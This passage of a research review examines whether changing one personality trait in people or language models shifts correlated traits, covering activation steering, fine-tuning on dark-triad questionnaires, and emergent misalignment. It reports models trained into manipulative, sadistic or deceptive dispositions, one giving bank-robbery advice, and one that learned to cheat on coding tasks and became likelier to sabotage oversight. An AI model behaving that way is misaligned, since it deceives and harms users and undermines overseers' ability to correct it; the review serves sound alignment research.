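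The changes were modest, however. Agency fell by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Someone whose agency declined unusually slowly would have dropped by .06 standard deviations, and someone whose agency declined unusually fast by .59. A correlation of .90 means that ranking people by how much they changed gives nearly the same order for both traits. It doesn't measure how large the changes were. Agency and extraversion also overlap in meaning, which may account for part of their correlation, but that explanation works less well for openness. A gradual change in how favourably people see themselves could affect all these scores, as could a new job that rewards both confidence and curiosity.

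Ratings by other people are again the best way to check. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, cite earlier research that found strong correlations between changes in different traits. They followed 259 American college students for a year and a half and had a friend, relative or other acquaintance rate each one. The students and their raters agreed well about the students' personalities at the start, but the changes that students reported did not correlate significantly with the changes that their raters reported for any trait.

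Changes in different traits did not line up across raters either. One of the larger correlations, between change in intellect as rated by the students and change in conscientiousness as rated by the other person, was −.19 and not statistically significant. Correlated change might exist mainly in people's views of themselves. But friends and relatives may also be slow to notice change, as Olaru and colleagues suggest, or the students may have changed too little for anybody to measure it well. If two raters can't agree that one trait has changed, their ratings are a poor test of whether two traits changed together.

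### Whether the correlates follow

Even if changing one trait does change its correlates, most of these studies could have missed it. For example, emotional stability and extraversion correlate at .33. If that correlation came entirely from the traits influencing each other, raising emotional stability by .52, the increase from the coaching app, would raise extraversion by .52 × .33 = .17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 540 people in each of two groups, or fewer if they adjusted for starting scores. For two traits that correlate at .10, the expected rise would be .05, and researchers would need nearly 6,000 people per group. A study of a few hundred people that finds no change in other traits is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

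The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that large off-target changes come entirely from the change in the targeted trait. During the first half of the eight-week course, extraversion rose half as much as emotional stability. Influence from one trait to the other could explain that whole rise only if the two correlated at about .50 in that group. Otherwise, direct practice, a better mood or more favourable self-ratings would have to account for the rest.

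The human evidence only weakly supports the claim that changing one trait also changes the traits correlated with it. Several traits often improve together, especially in therapy and drug treatment. But nobody has convincingly shown that a change in one Big Five trait caused a change in another, because the treatments could have affected both directly. A better trial would randomly assign people to practise one trait or another, use tasks that exercise only that trait, and count specific acts as well as asking for ratings.

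A mixed model of why traits covary fits these results best. Paroxetine's effects suggest that neuroticism and extraversion share a biological cause. Coaching has much narrower effects. It changes sociability and assertiveness by different amounts, so it probably doesn't act on a cause shared by all of extraversion. Traits may also influence each other weakly, which studies of this size can't rule out. Knowing what an intervention acts on therefore seems more useful for predicting which other traits it will change than knowing how traits correlate across people.

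## What happens to a model's other traits when one Big Five trait is changed

Most human trials are too small to show whether changing one trait changes the others. Language models are easier to experiment on, because researchers can raise or lower one trait, give the model the same prompts each time and score its replies on all five traits. Many studies don't score all five. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, adjusted single traits and predicted that others would change with them, but left measuring those changes to later work. Studies that did measure the other traits usually found some change in them, but their results differ on how large it is and how closely it follows human patterns.

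### Steering 13 models one trait at a time

Blas and colleagues steered 13 models from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They measured steering strength in units of half the distance between a model's average activations for the two opposite sets of statements that define a trait, which makes strengths comparable across layers. For each trait, they tried every layer, raising the strength one unit at a time until the text stopped being fluent, and kept the layer and strength that changed the trait most.

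To measure the traits, Blas and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write short scenarios that end in an open question. For example, someone walking home sees children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog and has to say what they would do. The steered model continued a reply that began "I would", and a simple text classifier for each trait scored the reply from 1 to 5. The classifier saw the reply without the scenario, so the scores measure how much a reply sounds like a person with the trait. Each classifier was also trained on the same statements that defined the trait's direction, which gives the targeted trait an advantage.

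The researchers steered toward and away from each trait at ten strengths, from zero to the best one, and scored all five traits each time. This produced 50 trends per model, one for each combination of steered trait, direction and scored trait. The targeted trait changed most, and usually steadily. A straight line explained at least 75% of the variation in 96% of the trends for targeted traits, but in only 56% of those for other traits.

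Blas and colleagues then checked whether the traits moved together as the metatraits stability and plasticity predict. Extraversion should rise with openness, agreeableness should rise with conscientiousness, and neuroticism should fall when either agreeableness or conscientiousness rises. A model matched on a pair only if the relation had the right sign in all four tests, which steered the model toward and away from each of the two traits. Agreeableness and conscientiousness matched in 10 models, neuroticism and agreeableness in 9, extraversion and openness in 4, and neuroticism and conscientiousness in 1. That is 24 of the 52 combinations of model and pair, or 46.15%. No model matched on all four pairs.

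This result supports the metatraits more than it seems to. If the signs were random, all four would be right one time in 16, so we would expect about one of the 13 models to match for each pair. Two of the pairs did far better than that. Neuroticism and conscientiousness did no better than chance, and in the one model that matched, Gemma 3 27B, only 22 of the 50 trends were straight enough to use. The 52 cases also include two Llama models for which this relation couldn't be calculated. A model can fail the test even if the relation isn't reversed. For example, if it sounds less conscientious whichever way its neuroticism moves, one of the signs will be wrong.

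### What the leakage measure shows

To summarise how much the other traits move, Blas and colleagues calculate a number they call leakage. For each model they build a five-by-five grid, M, with a row for each steered trait i and a column for each measured trait j. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the average of two correlations between the traits across the ten strengths, one from steering toward trait i and one from steering away from it. Leakage is then

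λ = (1/5) Σᵢ [ (1/4) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Mᵢⱼ| ]

Suppose the row for extraversion has entries of .9 for openness, .7 for agreeableness, .5 for conscientiousness and −.7 for neuroticism. Their absolute values average .7. If the other four rows average .6, λ is (.7 + 4 × .6)/5 = .62. The actual values of λ include .4 for Qwen3-8B, .6 for Qwen3-32B and .7 for Gemma 3 12B.

Blas and colleagues describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but λ is based on correlations, which don't measure how far a trait moves. Suppose steering raises extraversion from 3 to 4.8 in equal steps. If openness also rises from 3 in equal steps, the correlation is 1 whether openness ends at 4.8 or at 3.09. So λ measures how regularly the other traits move. To measure how far they move, we would divide the change in openness by the change in extraversion, which gives 1 in the first case and .05 in the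 second.

λ is also higher because Blas and colleagues used only trends in which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variation. Any two such trends must correlate at .5 or more, ignoring the sign, even if one of them is almost flat. An entry in the grid can fall below .5 only if the correlations from steering toward and away from the trait partly cancel out. This rule also excluded the 44% of off-target trends that were too irregular, which probably include those of many traits that hardly responded. A λ of .7 can therefore occur whether side effects are large or very small.

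### How much trait directions overlap

Researchers can also look for links between traits by comparing their directions. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built directions from 20,000 dialogues whose speakers were high or low in one Big Five trait. The cosines between the directions ranged from .68 for extraversion and openness to −.55 for agreeableness and neuroticism. The directions for extraversion and conscientiousness were almost at right angles, with a cosine of .04. If we reverse neuroticism to get emotional stability, all ten cosines are positive, as we would expect if there were a general factor of personality.

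In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each end of each trait from prompts telling a model to show or suppress the trait. They call these directions approximately orthogonal, meaning nearly at right angles, but some pairs overlap heavily. The cosine is .75 between the calm and dependable directions, .64 between outgoing and careless, and .60 between nervous and careless. The overlap between outgoing and careless suggests that extraversion and conscientiousness partly oppose each other, whereas the 2025 directions showed almost no relation between them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly orthogonal axes for the Big Five. It also reports that personality cues in a prompt easily override steering, so the same direction may have different effects in different conversations.

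Some of the overlap between traits comes from what the directions make a model write. Bhandari and colleagues steered a model away from conscientiousness and asked how it would approach an essay for a test. The model wrote that it planned to copy from a book, then that it wanted to play video games, and then "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things!" The reply is both careless and anxious. The dialogues may have portrayed careless people as anxious, so the direction for low conscientiousness could also carry some neuroticism.

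### Why overlapping directions may not produce overlapping behaviour

Feng and colleagues tested the overlap between nervous and careless by steering with the nervous direction alone. At a strength of 2, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 on a 100-point scale, while carelessness rose only from 2.8 to 18.2. The increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness, even though the cosine between the two directions was .60.

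The gap is even clearer in comparison with the careless direction, which raised carelessness by 81 points at a strength of 1. If carelessness depended only on how far the activations moved along that direction, and the two directions were about equally long, the nervous direction should have raised carelessness by .60 × 81 = 49 points at the same strength, but it raised it by 7.7.

The reason is that the direction researchers find for a trait needn't be the one to which the model's behaviour responds. For small amounts of steering, the change in trait j when we steer with the direction for trait i is approximately

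Δⱼ = α(gⱼ · vᵢ)

Here α is the steering strength, vᵢ is the direction used to steer trait i, and gⱼ is the direction in which moving the activations changes trait j fastest. The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The side effect depends on vᵢ and gⱼ, whereas a cosine compares vᵢ with vⱼ.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the nervous direction be (1, 0) and the careless direction (.6, .8), so that their cosine is .6. If careless behaviour responds only to the second coordinate, g is (0, 1). One unit of the careless direction then raises carelessness by .8, while one unit of the nervous direction doesn't change it. The nervous direction can also raise carelessness when the two directions are at right angles. If the careless direction is (0, 1) and g is (.6, .8), one unit of the nervous direction raises carelessness by .6.

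A trait may also change little because its score is already near the maximum. The calm and dependable directions have the highest cosine of the pairs above, but the model scored 93.5 out of 100 on dependability before any steering. Making it calmer could therefore raise that score by at most 6.5 points, however closely the two directions were aligned.

The same limit weakens a test that Feng and colleagues present as evidence of causal independence. They kept the outgoing direction at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate direction. Each unit of the compassionate direction raised agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6. But agreeableness started at about 91, so the direction could barely change it. We would expect such weak steering to change extraversion only slightly, even if the two traits were linked.

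### Forcing the directions apart

If overlap between the directions caused the side effects, putting the directions at right angles should remove them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this in Llama 3 and Ministral models with about 8 billion weights each. They compared the original directions with several adjusted versions, including one with all five exactly at right angles. GPT-4o-mini scored interview answers from 1 to 5, and the effect on each trait was the difference in its score between steering up and steering down.

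With the original directions, some other trait changed at least as much as the targeted one in 8 of the 10 combinations of model and targeted trait. For example, Llama scored 3.1 points higher on openness when steered toward openness than when steered away from it, but 3.5 points lower on neuroticism. This contradicts Blas and colleagues' finding that the targeted trait changes most, though their classifiers favoured that trait.

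| Average over five traits in two models | Original directions | Directions at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the targeted trait | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Largest change in another trait | 2.85 | 2.55 |
| Cases where another trait changed at least as much | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Separating the directions reduced the off-target change slightly, but most of it remained. The second row shows the largest of four side effects, so it overstates the typical side effect.

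The intended effect remained because the adjustment doesn't change the directions very much. Extraversion and openness, for example, have a cosine of .68, which means the angle between them is 47 degrees. Turning each direction outward by about 21.5 degrees makes them perpendicular, and each still has a cosine of .93 with its original. The geometry is more complicated with five directions, but the same principle applies.

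The 2025 paper reported that strict separation made steering much weaker. In the 2026 results, the main drawback was lower text quality. For steering toward extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the overlapping parts of the directions help the model write fluently.

Steering raised neuroticism by 3.1 points in Llama but by only 0.7 in Ministral, where extraversion fell by 1.2. In the 2025 study, Ministral scored 1.0 on neuroticism before steering, the lowest possible value. Its training may have made it hard to push toward anxiety, while its other traits could still change.

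A halo effect in the ratings from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have exaggerated the links, but the essay reply shows that some off-target change is in the text itself. Bhandari and colleagues list their reliance on model judges as a limitation.

Developers who want to set several traits at once have to deal with this interference. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that simply combining the directions for different traits fails. It puts the directions at right angles to each other, but the strongest safe setting for each trait still falls as more traits become active. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) instead extracts a new direction for each combination of traits, without assuming that single-trait directions add up correctly.

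### Training a model toward a trait

Fine-tuning could have different side effects, because it changes the model's weights instead of pushing its activations in one direction. Such training now often uses BIG5-CHAT, a dataset that Li and colleagues released in 2024 and that also supplied the dialogues for the 2025 directions. According to Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, the difference between high and low versions of a trait averaged 2.6 points when Li and colleagues used prompts, 2.7 when they fine-tuned models on example dialogues, and 2.9 when they trained models to prefer one reply over another. The trained traits were also related to the models' reasoning performance. In people, better cognitive performance goes with higher conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower extraversion and neuroticism.

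These averages are for the targeted traits. Each dialogue in such data specifies the speaker's level on one trait and leaves the other four unspecified, so if a model's other traits also change after training, the training text may be the cause. Researchers could check this by scoring the dialogues on all five traits before training.

Newer work tries to set all five traits at once. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) specify a personality as five numbers from 0 to 100. They train a small network to turn these numbers into 64 artificial tokens, which they place in front of the prompt. They train it on about 46,000 examples, including 16,000 Reddit comments by people whose Big Five scores are known. They also use questionnaires whose correct answers follow from the five numbers. In a second stage, they train a small add-on to the language model's weights to make its replies more natural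 without losing the personality.

They then gave three models 25 random personalities each and measured the five traits with questionnaires they hadn't used in training. The root mean square error across all five traits was 8.9 to 12.4 points, compared with about 28.9 for always guessing 50. Prompts gave errors of 18.0 to 25.4, and steering with all five directions gave 26.8 to 28.8, hardly better than guessing.

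Llama 3's error of 10.5 makes strong links between traits unlikely. Even if all of the error came from one trait, that trait would be off by only about 23 points, since √(5 × 10.5²) = 23.5. If raising extraversion always raised several other traits by 30 points, the error would be much larger.

But Cho and colleagues trained for this independence. In the questionnaire training, they set the level of each trait separately at random, so the model practised being careless and calm as often as careless and anxious. The result shows that training can separate traits in questionnaire answers, but not that they would stay separate if a developer trained only one of them. It also doesn't show whether the traits are separate in behaviour, because judges in the dialogue tests rated only the trait that each conversation was about.

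In one test, Cho and colleagues moved one trait from 0 to 100 while keeping the other four at 50, and correlated the requested level of that trait with the level they recovered. The correlations were between .97 and .99. Reporting the other four recovered scores from this test would have shown directly how far each of those traits drifted.

Another approach is to train a separate copy of a model for each trait and then combine the weight changes. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues tried this in 2025 and lost some control when they combined all five traits. This is evidence of interference, but it doesn't show which traits interfered with which. Handa, Wu and colleagues compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on one shared dataset in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*. The same design could show whether changes in untargeted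 traits depend on the method.

### Comparing each pair with people

The next table compares the ten pairs of traits with the human pattern. The signs for people follow from the general factor, on which all five traits load in the desirable direction. The three human figures come from the 377 students in Hudson and colleagues' study of weekly challenges. The cosines come from the 2025 directions, and the fourth column shows the number of matches in Blas and colleagues' test. The fifth column shows how one trait in the pair changed when Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered the other, with figures only where that change was the largest side effect with the original directions.

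| Pair | In people | Cosine | Models that match | Off-target change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | + | .33 | 10 of 13 | +2.8 | good |
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | − | −.55 | 9 of 13 | −3.1, −3.3 | fairly good |
| Extraversion, openness | + | .68 | 4 of 13 | + | mixed |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −.33 | −.41 | 1 of 13 | −2.9, −2.0 | mixed |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | −.33 | −.46 | not in test | −3.1, −1.2 | same sign |
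| Openness, neuroticism | − | −.48 | not in test | −3.5 | same sign |
| Agreeableness, extraversion | +.08 | .25 | not in test | +3.3 | same sign, far too strong |
| Agreeableness, openness | + | .37 | not in test | +3.3 | same sign |
| Conscientiousness, openness | + | .33 | not in test | + | same sign |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | + | .04 | not in test | – | unclear |

The other traits mostly move in the direction that human correlations suggest, but not by corresponding amounts. Agreeableness and extraversion were nearly unrelated among the students, but when Bhandari and colleagues steered Ministral toward extraversion, agreeableness rose by 3.3 points and extraversion itself by 3.1. Agreeableness and conscientiousness, the pair that most often matched the human pattern, correlated at only .05 in the European samples that researchers used to test the metatraits. Conscientiousness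 and neuroticism had one of the two strongest correlations among the students, but matched the human pattern in only one model. The strength of a human correlation therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how large or consistent a side effect will be in a steered model.

The conflict over conscientiousness and neuroticism may come from how the two teams measured the change. Bhandari and colleagues subtracted the score for steering down from the score for steering up, so a large change in one direction can hide a small change of the wrong sign in the other. Blas and colleagues required the change in each direction to have the right sign. Their classifiers also judged replies without the scenario, which can make carefulness hard to distinguish from worry. For example, checking the locks three times before leaving might show conscientiousness, anxiety or both, depending on whether there had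 been a burglary next door.

For the six pairs outside the metatrait test, the evidence on behaviour comes from only a few small models, and FATE-5 does not test any of the ten pairs in its trained models. The shared signs could reflect a single good-to-bad dimension, or what Bhandari and colleagues call a broader social axis. A single dimension should move the traits in the same proportions whichever one researchers steer. In Llama, neuroticism was the trait that changed most when they steered openness or extraversion, but it changed less than agreeableness when they steered agreeableness. A single dimension would not produce this reversal unless neuroticism had reached the end of its scale.

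## The dark triad and its common core

When researchers steer a model's Big Five traits, other traits often change too, but not in the fixed proportions that a single underlying dimension would produce. The dark triad traits are more likely to share such a dimension, because they overlap so much in people that psychologists disagree about whether they are separate. Machiavellianism combines cynicism with a readiness to manipulate others for long-term gain. Narcissism is grandiosity and entitlement, and psychopathy combines a lack of empathy with impulsiveness and thrill-seeking. If the three share a core in language models, training that gives a model one of them should also give it the other two.

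### One dark factor or three traits

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues tested 318 people and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than either was to narcissism.

In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that one disposition underlies all such traits. They called it the dark factor of personality, or D. It is the tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, compare D to the general factor of mental ability. In their model, a person's answer to an item about a dark trait is a sum:

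x = λD + μS + ε

Here D is the person's level on the dark factor and S is their level on one of five narrower themes: callousness, deceitfulness, narcissistic entitlement, sadism or vindictiveness. The item's loadings are λ and μ, and ε is everything else. The themes are unrelated to D and to one another, so an item about sadism and an item about entitlement correlate only through D. Two items about entitlement also correlate through their shared theme.

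D closely resembles the low end of honesty-humility, the factor that HEXACO adds to the Big Five. Across four studies with more than 2,500 people, Horsten and colleagues found that D and honesty-humility correlated at −.81, which means they shared about 66% of their variance. Hodson and colleagues (2018) had earlier reported up to 90% shared variance between low honesty-humility and the dark triad, and Muris and colleagues (2017) had called the triad largely redundant.

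Horsten and colleagues reply that foot length and body weight correlate at .82 in men without being the same thing. The two factors also differ in content. Someone who would pay to see a disliked classmate fail an exam is high on D, but this spite isn't greed, because it costs them money. D explained differences in empathy and distrust that honesty-humility did not, while honesty-humility explained some differences in pretentiousness that D did not. D also predicted dark traits four years later better than honesty-humility did, but the comparison favoured D because the researchers had calculated D from the same nine questionnaires that people answered again at the end.

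The difference affects which other traits we expect to change with the core. D correlates at −.45 with HEXACO agreeableness and −.32 with conscientiousness, so a model with a higher D might also become more quarrelsome and less careful. A link with agreeableness would also fit the human trial in which practising agreeableness lowered all three dark traits.

If D is real, the three traits may have little beyond it that matters for safety. *On the (number of) aversive traits* argues that what distinguishes each dark trait is mainly the parts that aren't harmful in themselves, such as poor impulse control in psychopathy. Narcissism may be a partial exception on the 27-item Short Dark Triad, the questionnaire most model studies use. According to Horsten and colleagues, its narcissism scale mostly measures grandiosity and a taste for authority, and leaves out the exploitative side, which is closest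 to D. We therefore expect narcissism scores to follow D less closely than scores on the other two traits do.

### Training models on dark questionnaires

Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned four models from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Meta. Each training example paired a questionnaire item with whichever answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", gave the higher score on a dark trait. There were 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, though the researchers dropped 20 psychopathy items for OpenAI's models because those items violated the company's usage policies. One version of each model was trained on all three sets, about 140 items.

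Each trained model then answered the Short Dark Triad five times. The table's first row gives the original models' average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other rows give the changes from those scores.

| Training items | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +.95 | +1.70 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +.79 | +1.42 |
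| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| All three sets | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

Training on Machiavellianism and training on psychopathy produced nearly the same profile of changes. The changes after psychopathy training were .83, .83 and .84 times those after Machiavellianism training, as we would expect if both treatments acted only through a shared factor. Psychopathy training had no extra effect on psychopathy, which rose more when the models were trained on Machiavellianism items.

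Narcissism training raised Machiavellianism 72% as much as Machiavellianism training did, and psychopathy 71% as much. If it had acted only through a shared factor, it should have raised narcissism by about .72 × .95 = .68. Narcissism rose by 1.04, so about .36 of the rise was specific to that trait. Models trained on all three sets, which include the narcissism items, show a similar excess of .31. We would expect this pattern from the equation for D, in which an item can depend on both the general factor and a narrower theme.

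The match to two decimal places is partly luck, because there were only seven original models and the trained versions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 1.27 on psychopathy. Averages also may not show how the change happened. Suppose training either makes a model adopt a single dark character or has no effect, and psychopathy training succeeds 83% as often as Machiavellianism training. The average changes would then be proportional even though no model had moved gradually along a dimension. Scores for individual models would show whether this happened.

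Lulla and colleagues also gave the models moral dilemmas and a game about lying. Harming someone serves a greater good in only half the dilemmas. For example, a drug with lethal side effects might cure either the flu or a deadly disease. In three rounds of the game, the model can mislead another player for its own gain, and in three others it can help that player by telling the truth.

| Training items | Chose harm for no greater good | Chose harm for a greater good | Selfish lies, out of 3 | Helpful truths, out of 3 |
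|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54% | 71% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Psychopathy | 50% | 71% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| Narcissism | 40% | 68% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| All three sets | 44% | 72% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

The dilemma results fit a shared factor fairly well, because Machiavellianism training had the largest effect of the three single-trait sets and narcissism training the smallest. The results for selfish lies don't fit, because the order is reversed and narcissism training increased them most. With so few models, the differences between .40, .50 and .59 extra lies could be due to chance.

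Lulla and colleagues see a parallel with their human participants, among whom selfish lying predicted narcissism. That parallel is weak, because their statistical model for narcissism had a cross-validated R² of −.09. It was slightly less accurate than guessing the average when tested on people whose data weren't used to fit it. The model for psychopathy had an R² of .54, so it provides a clearer human pattern for comparison.

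The best candidate for a shared mechanism is affective dissonance, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. It was the only measure that significantly predicted all three dark traits in people. In the fine-tuned models, it changed most after Machiavellianism training. The change was 78% as large after psychopathy training and 65% as large after narcissism training, close to the proportions for the dark traits themselves. But affective dissonance is also a questionnaire score, so it can't show whether training changed anything besides how the models describe themselves.

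### Similar items, extreme answers and self-report

The training questionnaires share no items with the Short Dark Triad, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. However, the training sets overlap in meaning. In the narcissism set, the model strongly agrees that it finds manipulating people easy, and in the psychopathy set it strongly disagrees that it finds this difficult. The Machiavellianism and psychopathy sets both contain advice to tell people what they want to hear. A model trained on narcissism has therefore also been trained on some Machiavellianism, and would score higher on both traits even if nothing inside it connected them.

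Overlapping items are a serious problem for the shared-factor interpretation because they could also explain why the traits rise together. To test this, researchers could train models only on items with no obvious connection to exploitation, such as enjoying attention or liking to look in the mirror. If psychopathy still rose in proportion to Machiavellianism, overlapping items would be a poor explanation.

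Extreme answers are less of a problem. The models learned to answer only "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", which may have enlarged the changes by making them avoid the middle of the scale. This can't explain why the changes were in the dark direction, because each answer was correct half the time, so the training didn't favour agreement. The original models also scored below the midpoint of 3 on all three traits, so exaggerating their existing answers would have lowered the scores. Lulla and colleagues trained other models on the opposite answers in the same format, and those models scored lower than the originals.

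The third objection is that models easily change how they describe themselves. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested seven models in situations that rewarded either a good or a bad impression, such as a job application or a court-ordered psychological evaluation. Most models scored lower on the dark triad when a good impression would help them and higher when a bad one would. Job applications generally had a stronger effect than court evaluations.

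In that study, Machiavellianism and narcissism changed most and psychopathy changed less consistently, whereas psychopathy changed most after fine-tuning. So the fine-tuned models probably did more than react to a cue about what impression to make. However, the two studies had only two models in common, and Popa and colleagues used a scenario-based test.

The fine-tuning study by Lulla and colleagues also included a cue. Its system prompt, a standing instruction, described the model as a research model trained to simulate personality profiles and told it to emulate the associated behaviour. In the dilemmas and the lying game, the models only had to make short choices with no real consequences. Testing them in ordinary conversation would be difficult, because they had become so prone to giving short answers that they followed other instructions poorly.

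### Steering that left lying unchanged

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed the dark traits in Llama 3.3 70B by steering it with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the model's activations, instead of fine-tuning it. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the seven models in the other study.

They chose features in two ways. First, they had the model explain its views on 140 dark-triad items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two sets of replies. The top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". Second, they searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". The two methods selected none of the same features.

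The study measured behaviour with 12 new short scenarios about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity. The model rated its likely choice in each from 1 to 5. The table compares the results at the same steering strength.

| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Scenarios | Chose harm for no greater good | Chose harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
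| Features from contrasting replies | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| The same features, reversed | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features from label search | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Prompt to be Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

The features from the label search made the model describe itself as darker without changing its choices in the scenarios. A developer who tested only the questionnaire would have thought that both sets of features worked. Berg and Lulla conclude that features chosen by label affect only self-description, but in the dilemmas those features increased harmful choices about as much as the others did. Even reversing the dark features increased harmful choices. The dilemmas may respond to almost any disturbance of the model, which would make them a poor measure of dark traits in the fine-tuned models too.

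The Short Dark Triad scores are also evidence against a single factor. Steering raised psychopathy by 1.35, Machiavellianism by .56 and narcissism by .36. Machiavellianism therefore rose 41% as much as psychopathy, compared with 88% after fine-tuning on Machiavellianism. Reversing the features lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy but raised narcissism again, by about .4. The steering figures come only from Llama, while the fine-tuning figures are averages across seven models, so some of the difference may be peculiar to Llama.

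The three features had different effects when Berg and Lulla tested them separately. The manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness, while the feature for acting without consequences increased both. These differences are good evidence for separate components. Their claim that the features reinforce one another has weaker support. They report that the combined effect on the scenarios, .77, exceeds the sum of the separate effects, but the separate effects (.19, .34 and .32) add up to .85. However, some individual choices changed only when all three features were active.

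The most surprising result is that steering did not consistently increase deception. The steered model was much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work, with both ratings rising from 2 to 4. But it still gave the lowest possible rating to letting a colleague take the blame and to hiding a car's defect from a buyer, and it made the same choices as before in a version of the lying game.

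The lying game is weak evidence, because the model gave the same answers even when a prompt told it to be a manipulative person. It also kept sending the same message when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so it may have been following a fixed preference instead of weighing the gain from lying. The two deception scenarios are better evidence. The Machiavellian prompt raised the average across all 12 scenarios to 4.83, which puts the total two points below the maximum, so both deception scenarios must have risen to at least 3. The model could therefore choose deception in them, but steering didn't make it do so.

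How separate exploitation and deception are also depends on how we classify the choices. Berg and Lulla count letting a useful misunderstanding continue as exploitation, and steering raised the model's willingness to do that from 2 to 3.6. In one of the dilemmas, steering also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Most people would call both choices deceptive, so steering seems to have left only two specific kinds of dishonesty unchanged.

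Fine-tuning, by contrast, increased selfish lies from 1.03 out of 3 to between 1.43 and 1.62. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected models against lying more than against exploitation. Fine-tuning might overcome that protection because it changes the weights. A simpler explanation is that the Machiavellianism items taught the models to reject the statements that honesty is always the best policy and that there is no excuse for lying. The steering features contained no such direct lesson. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need the fine-tuned Llama's results on the same scenarios.

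The two papers score affective dissonance in opposite directions, so their results seem to disagree even though both show models becoming more sadistic. Lulla and colleagues give high scores to models that don't enjoy others' suffering, and scores fell from 4.64 to 2.39 after Machiavellianism training. In Berg and Lulla, high scores mean that a model does enjoy it, and scores rose from 1.25 to 2.33 after steering. Subtracting the first pair of scores from 6 reverses their direction and gives a rise from 1.36 to 3.61, about twice as large as the rise from steering. Both methods left the models' ability to recognise emotions largely intact, as is typical of people with dark traits.

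### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Models can also become broadly harmful without any training on personality questionnaires. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow harmful training to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, while the original model had suggested freelance work.

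A dark core would explain well how training a model to give careless or harmful advice could affect everything else it does. If giving such advice goes with a general disregard for others, the training might strengthen that general disposition.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. From 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after harmful training, then steered the model with each one. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model toward it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better.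 Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison of training sets.

The other nine features fit a single factor less well. Several represent sarcasm or satire, which are not dark traits. Steering with a sarcasm feature made GPT-4o's factual answers less accurate. Steering with the toxic persona didn't, though it made the model recommend more illegal acts. The bad behaviour also differed by training set, with models trained on insecure code more likely to mention a desire for control and those trained on bad advice more likely to give harmful advice. If all the training acted through one core, the models should have shown the same mix of bad behaviours at different strengths.

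Deception can also increase without general malice. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet it scored zero on their main test of misalignment. In Llama, steering increased exploitation while some forms of deception stayed the same. The models and methods differ, but both results suggest that dishonesty and harmfulness can change separately. In people, D covers both, although the model of D allows deceitfulness to vary partly on its own.

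### Whether the misaligned character resembles a dark personality

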